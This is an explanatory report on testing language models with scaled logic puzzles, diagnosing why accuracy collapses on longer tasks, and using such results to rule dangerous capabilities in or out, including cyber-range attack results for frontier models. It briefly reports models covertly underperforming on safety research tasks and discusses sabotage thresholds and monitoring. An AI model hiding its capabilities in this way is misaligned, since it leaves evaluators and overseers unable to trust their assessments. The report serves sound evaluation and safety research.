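Stronger models do better on small formulas near the threshold. Srivastava and colleagues describe a formula with 12 variables and 52 clauses, a density of about 4.3, that both GPT-5 and o3 solved with a standard backtracking method. o3 used 4,215 tokens, about 1.5 times as many as GPT-5. The example may be easier than its density suggests, because GPT-5's working begins with clauses that contain only one option, which a true random 3-SAT formula does not have.

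GPT-5 Pro's large lead over other models on the logic formulas of Utsho and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their scale is the ratio of clauses to variables, so moving up it also makes the formula longer and changes how likely it is to have a solution. GPT-5 Pro's result shows that the other models' failures were not inevitable, but it doesn't show which of these changes caused them.

Parity may be a more lasting difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 to write proofs that a computer could check. It identifies Tseitin formulas as a core weakness because the models could not reliably combine many odd-or-even rules into one conclusion. In some cases, the models refused to try. GPT-5.2 stated that no proof could exist for a problem that had one, and o3 left out another proof as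 too complex.

Solver effort is also a poor guide to this weakness. Conventional solvers struggle with large expanders because they reason one clause at a time, but adding up the rules settles an expander as quickly as a ladder. A model that noticed the total was odd would not need to search in either case, while one that missed it might fail on both. The model's verdict alone would not show whether it had noticed.

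Some developers now train models to hand the search to a solver. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) rewards a model for the right verdict and for writing a formula logically equivalent to the original puzzle. The penalty for a wrong verdict is slightly larger than the reward for a right one, and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that guesses at random scores lower on average than one that admits it is unsure. The solver does the hard search, so the difficulty for the model lies in translating the puzzle correctly.

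### How well solver effort predicts failure

The best evidence that language models struggle with classically hard problems comes from comparing broad problem types. R1 was almost perfect on 2-SAT formulas with up to ten variables and showed no dip at the threshold, but it still struggled with 3-SAT in the hard region. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 stayed strong on matched 2-SAT pairs with up to 50 variables, but rarely finished 3-SAT pairs of that size. We would expect these results from models that carry out some real search. But 2-SAT formulas have shorter clauses and need only about a quarter as many to reach their threshold, so models could do better on them partly because there is less to read and write.

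Even here, GPT-5's performance depends on how the problem is expressed. Zhang and colleagues converted their 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. The conversion keeps the answers the same, but GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, close to the level of guessing. The standard conversion turns a formula of that size into a network of more than 300 points, so the model had far more to keep track of.

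Within a single type of problem, solver effort has so far been a poor predictor of where language models fail. The dip that Hazra and colleagues found is real, but a shortage of solutions and a preference for one answer can produce the same curve in formulas with ten variables. When Verma kept the density nearly constant and varied the solver's effort, which formulas were harder varied from model to model. Models also failed on long 2-SAT formulas that a solver handles with almost no effort. Length, wording and the number of details to track have mattered at least as much as solver effort.

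This conclusion is best supported for models that don't write out long reasoning. It is still open for strong reasoning models, because the evidence is mainly R1's results on very small formulas, GPT-5's results with many timeouts, and Nemotron's token counts. A model that searches systematically and rarely makes mistakes should eventually fail where the search gets long, which would move its performance cliff closer to where classical solvers struggle.

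An evaluator can still use a solver to rule out the explanation that a formula was too hard to solve. Every formula in these experiments was small enough for a solver to settle, and the expanders with 60 variables took only a few thousand conflicts, well under a second of work. When a model fails on a formula like that, the cause is the way the model works or the way the test was set up, even if the clause density is exactly 4.267.

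## Designing a test that separates the causes

A cliff on an existing test usually has several possible explanations, because a larger puzzle tends to need more tokens, more steps and more search at once. An evaluator who generates new puzzles can change these one at a time. The design below does this for logic formulas, but it works for any puzzle with separate controls for length and difficulty.

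### Vary length and search separately

Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. In seven of the 15 puzzle types in *NOLLI* (2026), an obvious measure of size did not grow with measured difficulty. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) reports that how much the list of moves can be compressed, a measure of how repetitive the solution is, predicts models' success much better than the number of moves does.

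Two benchmarks vary the sources of difficulty separately. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) uses generated mazes and varies the number of steps, the number of locked doors and the share of irrelevant facts. For mazes of similar length, irrelevant facts alone cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from over 70% to about 20%. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which a series of statements changes people's clothes, location and other attributes, and the model has to report one person's final state. Its factorial design tests every combination of five difficulty levels, four lengths and seven shares of relevant statements.

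For logic formulas, the evaluator can build each instance from two parts. The core is a random 3-SAT formula with 20 variables, which takes some search to solve. The tail is a chain of extra variables, each of which must either copy the one before it or take the opposite value. The tail makes the solution longer but adds no choices, because the core determines every value in it. The evaluator then combines several tail lengths with a sparse core (3 clauses per variable) and a dense one (4.2). If length and search cause failures independently, the dense core should lower the success rate by the same proportion at every length.

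The dense core has 84 clauses and the sparse one has 60. Repeating 24 of the sparse core's clauses makes the two prompts equally long without changing any solutions.

The dense cores average about 14 solutions and the sparse ones about 348, so the evaluator should count each formula's solutions as part of the usual solvability check. The evaluator should also record solver effort separately, as *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) does for railway puzzles by counting the positions a search program visits before it finds a solution. A single count depends partly on luck, so for small formulas it is better to average the number of dead ends over many runs that try the variables in different orders. The model should have to give a working assignment, because if it only had to say whether a formula is solvable, the test would need paired formulas like those of Zhang and colleagues.

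### Draw many instances

If a model's true success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence (one-sided):

| Failures in a row | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Small samples are still common. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses five instances for each puzzle and difficulty level.

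The usual error bar, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is useless here because it shrinks to zero when a model fails every time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For no successes in 25 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 13%. Its upper end is slightly higher than the limit in the table because the interval is two-sided.

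Repeated attempts at the same instance are a poor substitute for new instances. With n instances and r attempts at each, the variance of the measured accuracy is B/n + W/(nr), where B is the variance between instances and W is the variance between attempts at one instance. Extra attempts reduce only the second term. If a model fails ten attempts at each of ten formulas, the 100 failures may amount to only ten independent results, so the model might still solve up to 26% of such formulas. If it failed one attempt at each of 100 different formulas, that upper limit would be 3%.

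*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, provides a regression method that estimates both kinds of variance. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about a cliff is normally about the wider population, which is every instance the generator could produce, so its interval has to account for which instances were sampled.

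Other official guidance covers less about designing a test like this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and interpret its results.

### Sweep the output budget and log how each run ends

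The evaluator should run the same formulas with increasing token budgets until nearly every run finishes. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, going from 1,024 to 4,096 made almost no difference. But one increase may not be enough. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on 58% of sampled mathematics problems with a budget of 600, and still on 22% with 4,096.

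CogniLoad limited the prompt and response together to 32,000 tokens. On puzzles with 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded this limit in 280 of 350 runs, so at least four in five of its failures at that length came from running out of tokens. GPT-5 exceeded it in only 32 of 350 runs, a little over a third of its failures. Accuracy can therefore drop with length for different reasons in different models.

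The log for each run should include the number of tokens, the reason the run stopped, any core clause that the answer breaks, and the first wrong value in the tail. The provider's stop signal may be missing. Verma received none for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and instead treated a response as unfinished if it had used at least 95% of the budget, as 45 of 171 had.

Mistakes that the model corrects in its working are also worth logging, because recovery can greatly improve the chance of finishing a long task. In a simple calculation from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a 3% chance of an error at each step has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing if it never recovers. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, that rises to about 60%.

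### What each cause predicts

The evaluator then makes four changes, one at a time, and compares the results on the same or closely matched formulas:

| Cause of the cliff | Larger output budget | One step per call | Denser core, same size | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output budget too small | Large gain | Large gain | Loss if the model writes more working | No change |
| Constant step error rate | No change | No change without voting | No change | No change |
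| Step error rate that rises with length | No change | Gain | No change | No change |
| Difficult search | Gain if runs were still searching | Little gain | Loss | No change |
| Recall of familiar puzzles | No change | Little change | No clear pattern | Loss |

A constant step error rate and a faulty grader both predict no change in any column, so identifying a constant error rate as the cause requires positive evidence, such as a steady rate of first errors in the log. Splitting the task also helps only if the model receives the correct position each time without being told the next move, since a prompt that includes the next move gives away part of the solution.

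The evaluator should make these changes at a size where the model still succeeds fairly often, so that a drop in its score can be seen. The evaluator can then try a second wording and a second answer format, such as a list of true variables instead of a value for each one, to see whether the cliff still occurs at the same puzzle size.

It is best to decide how to interpret the results before running the test. To support the hypothesis, Verma required a statistically supported gap of at least 20 percentage points between two kinds of formula in at least two of three models. A gap below 10 points counted as evidence against it. With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistical software library, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for this.

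### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator tests one model on 100 formulas at each of four tail lengths, all with the sparse core, then repeats the test on the same formulas with a larger budget.

| Copied variables | 8,000 tokens: solved | Wrong | Unfinished | 32,000 tokens: solved | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
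| 50 | 91 | 8 | 1 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 58 | 12 | 30 | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| 200 | 3 | 5 | 92 | 70 | 29 | 1 |

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the success rate falls sharply between 50 and 200 copied variables. Unfinished runs count as failures if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do within that limit. If the evaluator wants to know what it could do with more tokens, the outcomes of those runs are unknown, and the success rate at 200 copies could be anywhere from 3% to 95%.

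Leaving out the unfinished runs doesn't solve the problem, because the runs that finish are not typical. At 200 copies, the model solved three of the eight formulas it finished, or 38%, but it solved 70% with the larger budget. Other tests show the opposite bias. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0% accuracy for responses that finished within 512 tokens and 31.8% for those that did not. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calculates the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy among finished runs by multiplying the share of unfinished runs by the difference in pass rate between finished and unfinished runs. The gap was about 22 points for one model on one task.

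*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats right and wrong answers as competing outcomes. At every token budget, it estimates the probabilities of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer yet, which add up to 1. In its data on mathematics problems, weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while stronger ones more often ran out of tokens. The method makes predictions only up to the largest budget tested, so the invented 8,000-token runs could not be used to predict results at 32,000.

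### Locating the cliff and comparing curves

The evaluator can define the cliff's position as the length at which the model solves half the formulas. In the 8,000-token data, a straight line between the results at 100 and 200 copies, on a logarithmic length scale, reaches 50% at about 111 copies. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator draws 100 formulas with replacement from the original 100 at each length, recalculates the position, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the positions range from roughly 97 to 120 copies. If the model attempted each formula several times, each draw of a formula must include all its attempts. Testing a few more lengths around 100 would narrow the interval. The crossing method for solvers cannot be used here because it needs a separate curve for each of several formula sizes.

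The shape of the curve is also informative, because a constant step error rate would produce an exponential curve, exp(−λT) for T copies. A logistic curve, 1/(1 + (T/T₅₀)^b), has a separate parameter b for steepness, so it can fit a sudden drop. The evaluator fits both curves by maximum likelihood and compares them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n the number of runs and L the likelihood of the data. A lower BIC is better, and the first term penalises the logistic curve for its extra parameter.

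| Budget | BIC, exponential | BIC, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 342 | 283 |
| 32,000 tokens | 318 | 324 |

With 8,000 tokens, the exponential curve fits very badly, predicting 27 successes at 200 copies when there were three. The logistic curve fits far better but still not well. It predicts 49 successes at 100 copies instead of 58 and puts the 50% point at 99 copies instead of 111, so the interval from simple interpolation is safer here.

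With 32,000 tokens, the two curves fit almost equally well, and the exponential curve is preferable only because it has one fewer parameter. Their predictions differ more for longer formulas. At 800 copies, the exponential curve predicts 23% success and the logistic curve 35%, so testing another 100 formulas of that length would probably show which is closer.

Real data have the same problem. Hamilton (2026) fitted logistic and Weibull curves to METR's results for AI agents. The Weibull curve extends the exponential one by letting the error rate rise or fall during a task. Each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, notes that the two curves still differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Extrapolating the 50% point is risky too. Kaiser and colleagues' logistic fit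 places it at 383 statements for GPT-5, although their longest puzzles had 250.

### Survival analysis of first errors

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also works for studying how long an answer stays correct. At each step, the evaluator divides the number of answers whose first error occurs at that step by the number that were correct up to that point. This fraction is the hazard, or step error rate. The probability of completing all T steps without an error is the product of 1 minus the hazard at each step, which equals p^T if the hazard is constant at 1 − p.

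In the invented runs with the sparse core, every wrong answer had a mistake in the tail and none in the core. For 200 copies and 32,000 tokens, the log shows:

| Copies | Answers still correct at the start | First errors | Error rate per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100 | 9 | 0.19% |
| 51–100 | 91 | 7 | 0.16% |
| 101–150 | 84 | 8 | 0.20% |
| 151–200 | 75 | 5 | 0.14% |

The unfinished answer was correct up to copy 150, so it counts in the first three rows and then drops out. This assumes that unfinished answers, if continued, would have contained errors at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful when many answers are unfinished, since a model often writes more when it is struggling. With 92 unfinished runs, the evaluator should raise the budget instead of relying on the correction.

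The error rate is steady within these answers, but the model could still be less reliable on longer formulas from the start. To check, the evaluator compares the first 25 copies at all four lengths. They contain five, four, five and four first errors per 100 answers, which shows no sign of lower reliability on longer formulas. Ramezanali and colleagues did find this effect in their mazes, where an error at step 5 was much more likely on an 80-step problem than on a 20-step one. Their accuracy curves still looked roughly exponential, so a good exponential fit does not prove that the error rate per step is constant.

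Raw counts of first errors can mislead because fewer answers reach the later steps. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that first errors in 14 models' mathematical reasoning were most common at steps 3 to 5, and calculated hazards from these positions. Mixing easy and hard instances can also make the hazard appear to fall at later steps. Suppose a model has a 4% error rate per step on half the instances and makes no errors on the rest. The combined error rate starts at 2% but drops to about 0.5% after 50 steps, because most of the answers still correct by then are for the easy instances.

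### The verdict, and a case with two causes left

At 200 copies, the larger budget turned 68 failures into successes and one success into a failure. With 32,000 tokens, the model solved 70 of the 100 formulas. At that same budget, it solved 73 when asked for one copy per call and 68 when the variables were renamed, and both differences could easily be chance. The output budget therefore caused the cliff. The remaining gradual decline fits a constant error rate of about 0.18% per copy, which would put the 50% horizon at about 376 copies, well beyond the lengths tested.

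The dense core's effect is harder to explain. With 32,000 tokens and 25 copies, the model solved 53 of 100 formulas with the dense core, compared with 95 with the sparse core. With 200 copies, it solved 40, compared with 70. In both cases it solved about 57% as many formulas with the dense core, so the core's effect doesn't seem to depend on length.

Several causes are easy to rule out. At 25 copies, only four runs were unfinished, so the budget can explain at most four of the 47 failures. Renaming the variables changed the score only from 53 to 51. The prompts were equally long. Of the 43 wrong answers, 40 broke a core clause, so mistakes in the tail were not the main problem.

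This leaves two explanations. The model may make mistakes during a longer search, or it may mostly guess and do worse because fewer assignments work. The evaluator divides the 100 dense formulas at the median number of solutions and at the median solver effort:

| | More solutions | Fewer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Low solver effort | 35 of 44 solved | 3 of 6 solved |
| High solver effort | 3 of 6 solved | 12 of 44 solved |

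Formulas with few solutions usually also took the solver more effort, so only 12 formulas can help separate the two explanations. For three successes in six, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 81%. That range includes the success rates in both large groups, 80% and 27%, so either explanation could be right, or both.

The evaluator should generate several thousand new dense formulas, since rerunning the same ones would add little. The evaluator should then select 100 that take a lot of solver effort and 100 that take little, matching the two groups on the number of solutions. If solver effort makes a 20-point difference, a test of this size would detect it about four times in five. Without this test, the evaluator can report that the model does worse on dense cores, but not that it fails because the search is hard.

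## What a cliff can show about dangerous capabilities

Even when an evaluator knows why a model fails on longer tasks, someone still has to decide whether the failure makes the model safe to release. That decision depends on how the developer defines a dangerous level of ability and what evidence it accepts that a model is below it.

### How developers define the thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly define their capability thresholds by the harm a model could help cause. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would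 otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. The other two cover automated research and AI systems that could carry out sabotage where people rely on them heavily.

The research threshold is the only one of the four with numbers. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was a plausible cause.

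OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

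Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks.

These definitions do not specify a test score or a number of steps, so evaluators need an argument that connects their results to the threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework does not describe its capability tests in detail either.

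### Ruling a capability out

A single success on a fair test can show that a model has an ability, though not how reliably it can use it. To argue from a failure that the model is below a threshold, an evaluator has to defend several assumptions:

- Anyone who wanted to cause the harm would need the ability that the test measures.
- The test is no harder than the real task.
- The evaluator's prompts, tools and budget brought out at least as much ability as an attacker could.
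- The model was trying to succeed.
- The model, or the tools around it, will not improve enough to change the result before the next test.

A cliff on a scaled test doesn't settle most of these assumptions. It may count against ruling the capability out, because a model with a cliff succeeds almost every time on the smaller versions. If the larger versions use the same kinds of steps, the model already has the skills it needs and lacks only the reliability to combine them. Attackers can make up for this unreliability by splitting the task, checking each part and retrying, much as MAKER did in the Tower of Hanoi. The capability is easier to rule out when a model fails even the smallest version, because splitting up the task would not help it.

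Cliffs are more informative about sabotage by the model itself, since nobody would be dividing the work for it or correcting its mistakes. But a company may run thousands of copies of a model, and a rare success could be enough.

The assumption that the model was trying also needs evidence, because a model may underperform without saying so, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

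Anthropic expects the case that models won't commit sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, while the risk is only plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add other evidence, such as monitoring and tests of whether models tend to deceive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already combines several such claims. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and separately that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent most of the harm if the models were misaligned. One limitation it lists is that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

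In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical capability in cybersecurity, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

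OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the definition, but because it might, the company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, prompted by the Astra results and a separate security incident. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

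### A task with 30 steps

A simple calculation shows how little a few failed runs can rule out. Suppose a harmful task has 30 steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, and one failed step ends the attempt:

| Success rate per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 35% | 8.6 |
| 95% | 21% | 91% | 14.9 |
| 99% | 74% | over 99.9% | 25.8 |

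If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes a 30-step task in about 4% of attempts. An evaluator who runs the test ten times then has a 65% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who can try 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success.

The figures for repeated attempts rest on the assumptions that the attempts are independent and that failure has little consequence. If the model gets stuck at the same step every time, further attempts won't help. On a closely monitored network, the first failure may also alert the defenders. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack can move on to the next one, so even a 4% success rate could be dangerous.

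Better elicitation can matter more than extra attempts. Suppose the evaluator adds a tool that tells the model whether each step worked and lets it retry a failed step once. If the retry also has a 90% chance of success, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 4% to 74%, although the model has not changed. An evaluator who tests without such a tool can't rule out that an attacker could succeed with one.

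Google addresses this by trying to give models suitable software, computing power and other help during its tests. It also acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder to bring out a model's capabilities than Google does when assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does.

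The same calculation shows why developers need a safety margin. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate on the 30-step task dangerous. The model reaches that level when its step error rate falls to about 2.3%. If the error rate could halve twice before the next test, the developer has to act while the rate is still about 9.1%. At that point the model succeeds on only about 6% of attempts, and there is a better than even chance that ten test runs would all fail.

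The number of complete runs is therefore a poor early warning. The average number of steps completed is more useful because it would be about nine at the warning level and 21 at the dangerous level. Evaluators can measure that difference with far fewer runs.

Google builds this kind of margin into its "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress is too fast for that margin, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

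A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on retesting in the same way. Other people can keep improving the prompts and tools around the model, and the developer can't withdraw it if a later test goes badly. The margin would have to allow for all the improvements outsiders might make.

### Results from multi-step cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress on long attacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimated in one report that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and in a later report 20 hours.

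*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* added a newer model in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May:

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete runs |
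|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Up to 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps that models completed rose rapidly well before any of them finished the attack. An evaluator who counted only complete runs would have seen no difference between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6.

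The results also depend on the token budget. Across the models tested, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no technical skill from the person running the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore poor evidence about what an attacker could do with a few hundred dollars.

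AISI's shorter security tasks give a clearer example of a token budget hiding an ability. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks to compare them over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. The limit makes sense for comparing models, but it would be misleading to cite a failure under it as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

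The 30-step calculation only roughly describes these attacks. If the error rate were the same at every step and each run ended at its first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply about two complete runs in ten, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply between four and five. Opus 4.6 actually completed none, and Mythos Preview completed three. Gaps of this size could arise by chance in such small samples, but a few unusually difficult steps could also be holding the models back. If so, someone who could help a model with just those steps might get much further than the average suggests.

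AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. In May, a later version of the same model solved the range in three of ten attempts. The April failure therefore did not justify a claim that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems, and the May result contradicted such a claim about a month later.

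AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

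Some of this apparent jump comes from using a single all-or-nothing test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 security challenges of varying difficulty. Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). This improvement is large but far less abrupt than going from no successful runs to all of them. Testing models on tasks at many levels of difficulty gives evaluators a better chance of noticing when a model is approaching a threshold.

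The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can break into a fairly secure network without human help, but much weaker evidence that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a well-defended company.

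Tests on other ranges have been less alarming. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* found that leading systems could exploit real web vulnerabilities and move through networks like those of a business, but were far from reliable at completing whole attacks. They struggled with long series of steps after breaking in, and their results varied a lot between runs. These findings are useful evidence about the models of the time, but with so much variation, a few failed runs are a weak basis for ruling out a capability.

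### Do puzzle cliffs carry over to real tasks?

Real tasks differ from puzzles in ways that could make a cliff appear earlier or later. A failed command on a computer network often produces an error message, so the model can notice the mistake and try something else, whereas most puzzle tests fail the whole answer at the first wrong move. But a mistake on a real network may also alert defenders, and AISI's ranges don't penalize that. Larger token budgets kept improving results on The Last Ones, while the reasoning models in the Apple study began to use fewer tokens as they approached the collapse.

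In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to connect puzzles to real tasks by measuring both on the same scale. Their Deep Reasoning Dataset has 2,220 examples. In one version, the model sees a list of one-way links between numbered points and has to find a path from one point to another. In the other, the links become statements such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the model has to give the next step in a proof.

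The main difficulty parameter is lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the right first step. Suppose the solver starts at point 5, which leads to points 3 and 4. Point 3 leads to the goal, point 6, while point 4 leads only to point 1, a dead end. The solver has to look two links ahead to choose correctly, so the lookahead is 2. The examples go up to a lookahead of 800.

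OpenAI's o3-mini was 99% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 96% accurate on an older set of path-finding problems, but the average lookahead in that set was less than 2. On the new dataset, accuracy in finding paths dropped abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches to choose from. Accuracy on the proof version collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It stayed above zero beyond that, but with two possible next steps it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

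The output budget and the difficulty of the puzzles don't explain this well. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, and an ordinary program can find the path in time proportional to the size of the puzzle. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's working on 20 puzzles where it had wrongly concluded that there was no path, and in 15 of them it had overlooked a link it needed later. Accuracy also fell on long chains with no branches, but it was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in order. A short program that sorted the list would have removed the cliff for those chains.

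Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured real data. In a large knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, about 99% of pairs of points had a lookahead of 100 or less, which was within the range the models could handle. A combined collection of 24 other network datasets gave the same result. They concluded that most real-world examples are in this range, but that a long tail of harder ones is beyond it.

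The data support that conclusion better for networks than for proofs. In a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length was 16 lines and the 75th percentile was 32. If the number of lines is comparable to lookahead, as the researchers assume, about half the proofs were past the length at which accuracy began to collapse, and a quarter were past the length at which the collapse ended. The comparison is rough, because a line of a proof may involve much more or less work than a step in a puzzle. The network percentiles also count every pair of points equally, although people would ask about some pairs far more often than others.

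The long tail offers little protection against misuse because attackers can choose their tasks. If one way into a network needs 200 dependent steps and another needs 20, an attacker will take the shorter one. Evaluators should estimate the length of the easiest route to the harm rather than that of a typical task. The tail matters more to people who depend on a model for legitimate work, since they can't always choose an easier problem.

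The dataset supports the expectation that models generally become less reliable on longer tasks when they work without tools or checks. An evaluator can't use it to predict where reliability will drop in a cyberattack or a biology project. The models in the study also date from 2024 and 2025, so the positions of their cliffs are a poor guide to those of current models.

### When instance hardness could set a limit

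A hard problem could limit what any attacker can do, with or without AI. Suppose the only way to read a stolen file is to guess its random 128-bit encryption key. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a computer trying 10^18 per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. An evaluator wouldn't need to test a language model to know that it couldn't guess the key.

For a limit like this to support a safety decision, several things have to be true:

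- The harm must require solving the problem, with no way around it.
- An approximate solution must be useless to the attacker.
- The particular instances involved must be hard, since a problem that is NP-hard in general can still have many easy instances.
- The instances must be large enough to defeat every known method, including ordinary software that the model could run.

These conditions rarely hold for the abilities in the developers' frameworks. Many of the thresholds describe work that skilled people can already do, such as developing a weapon or breaking into a protected network. These problems can therefore be solved in practice, and the question is whether the model can replace or help the specialists who solve them.

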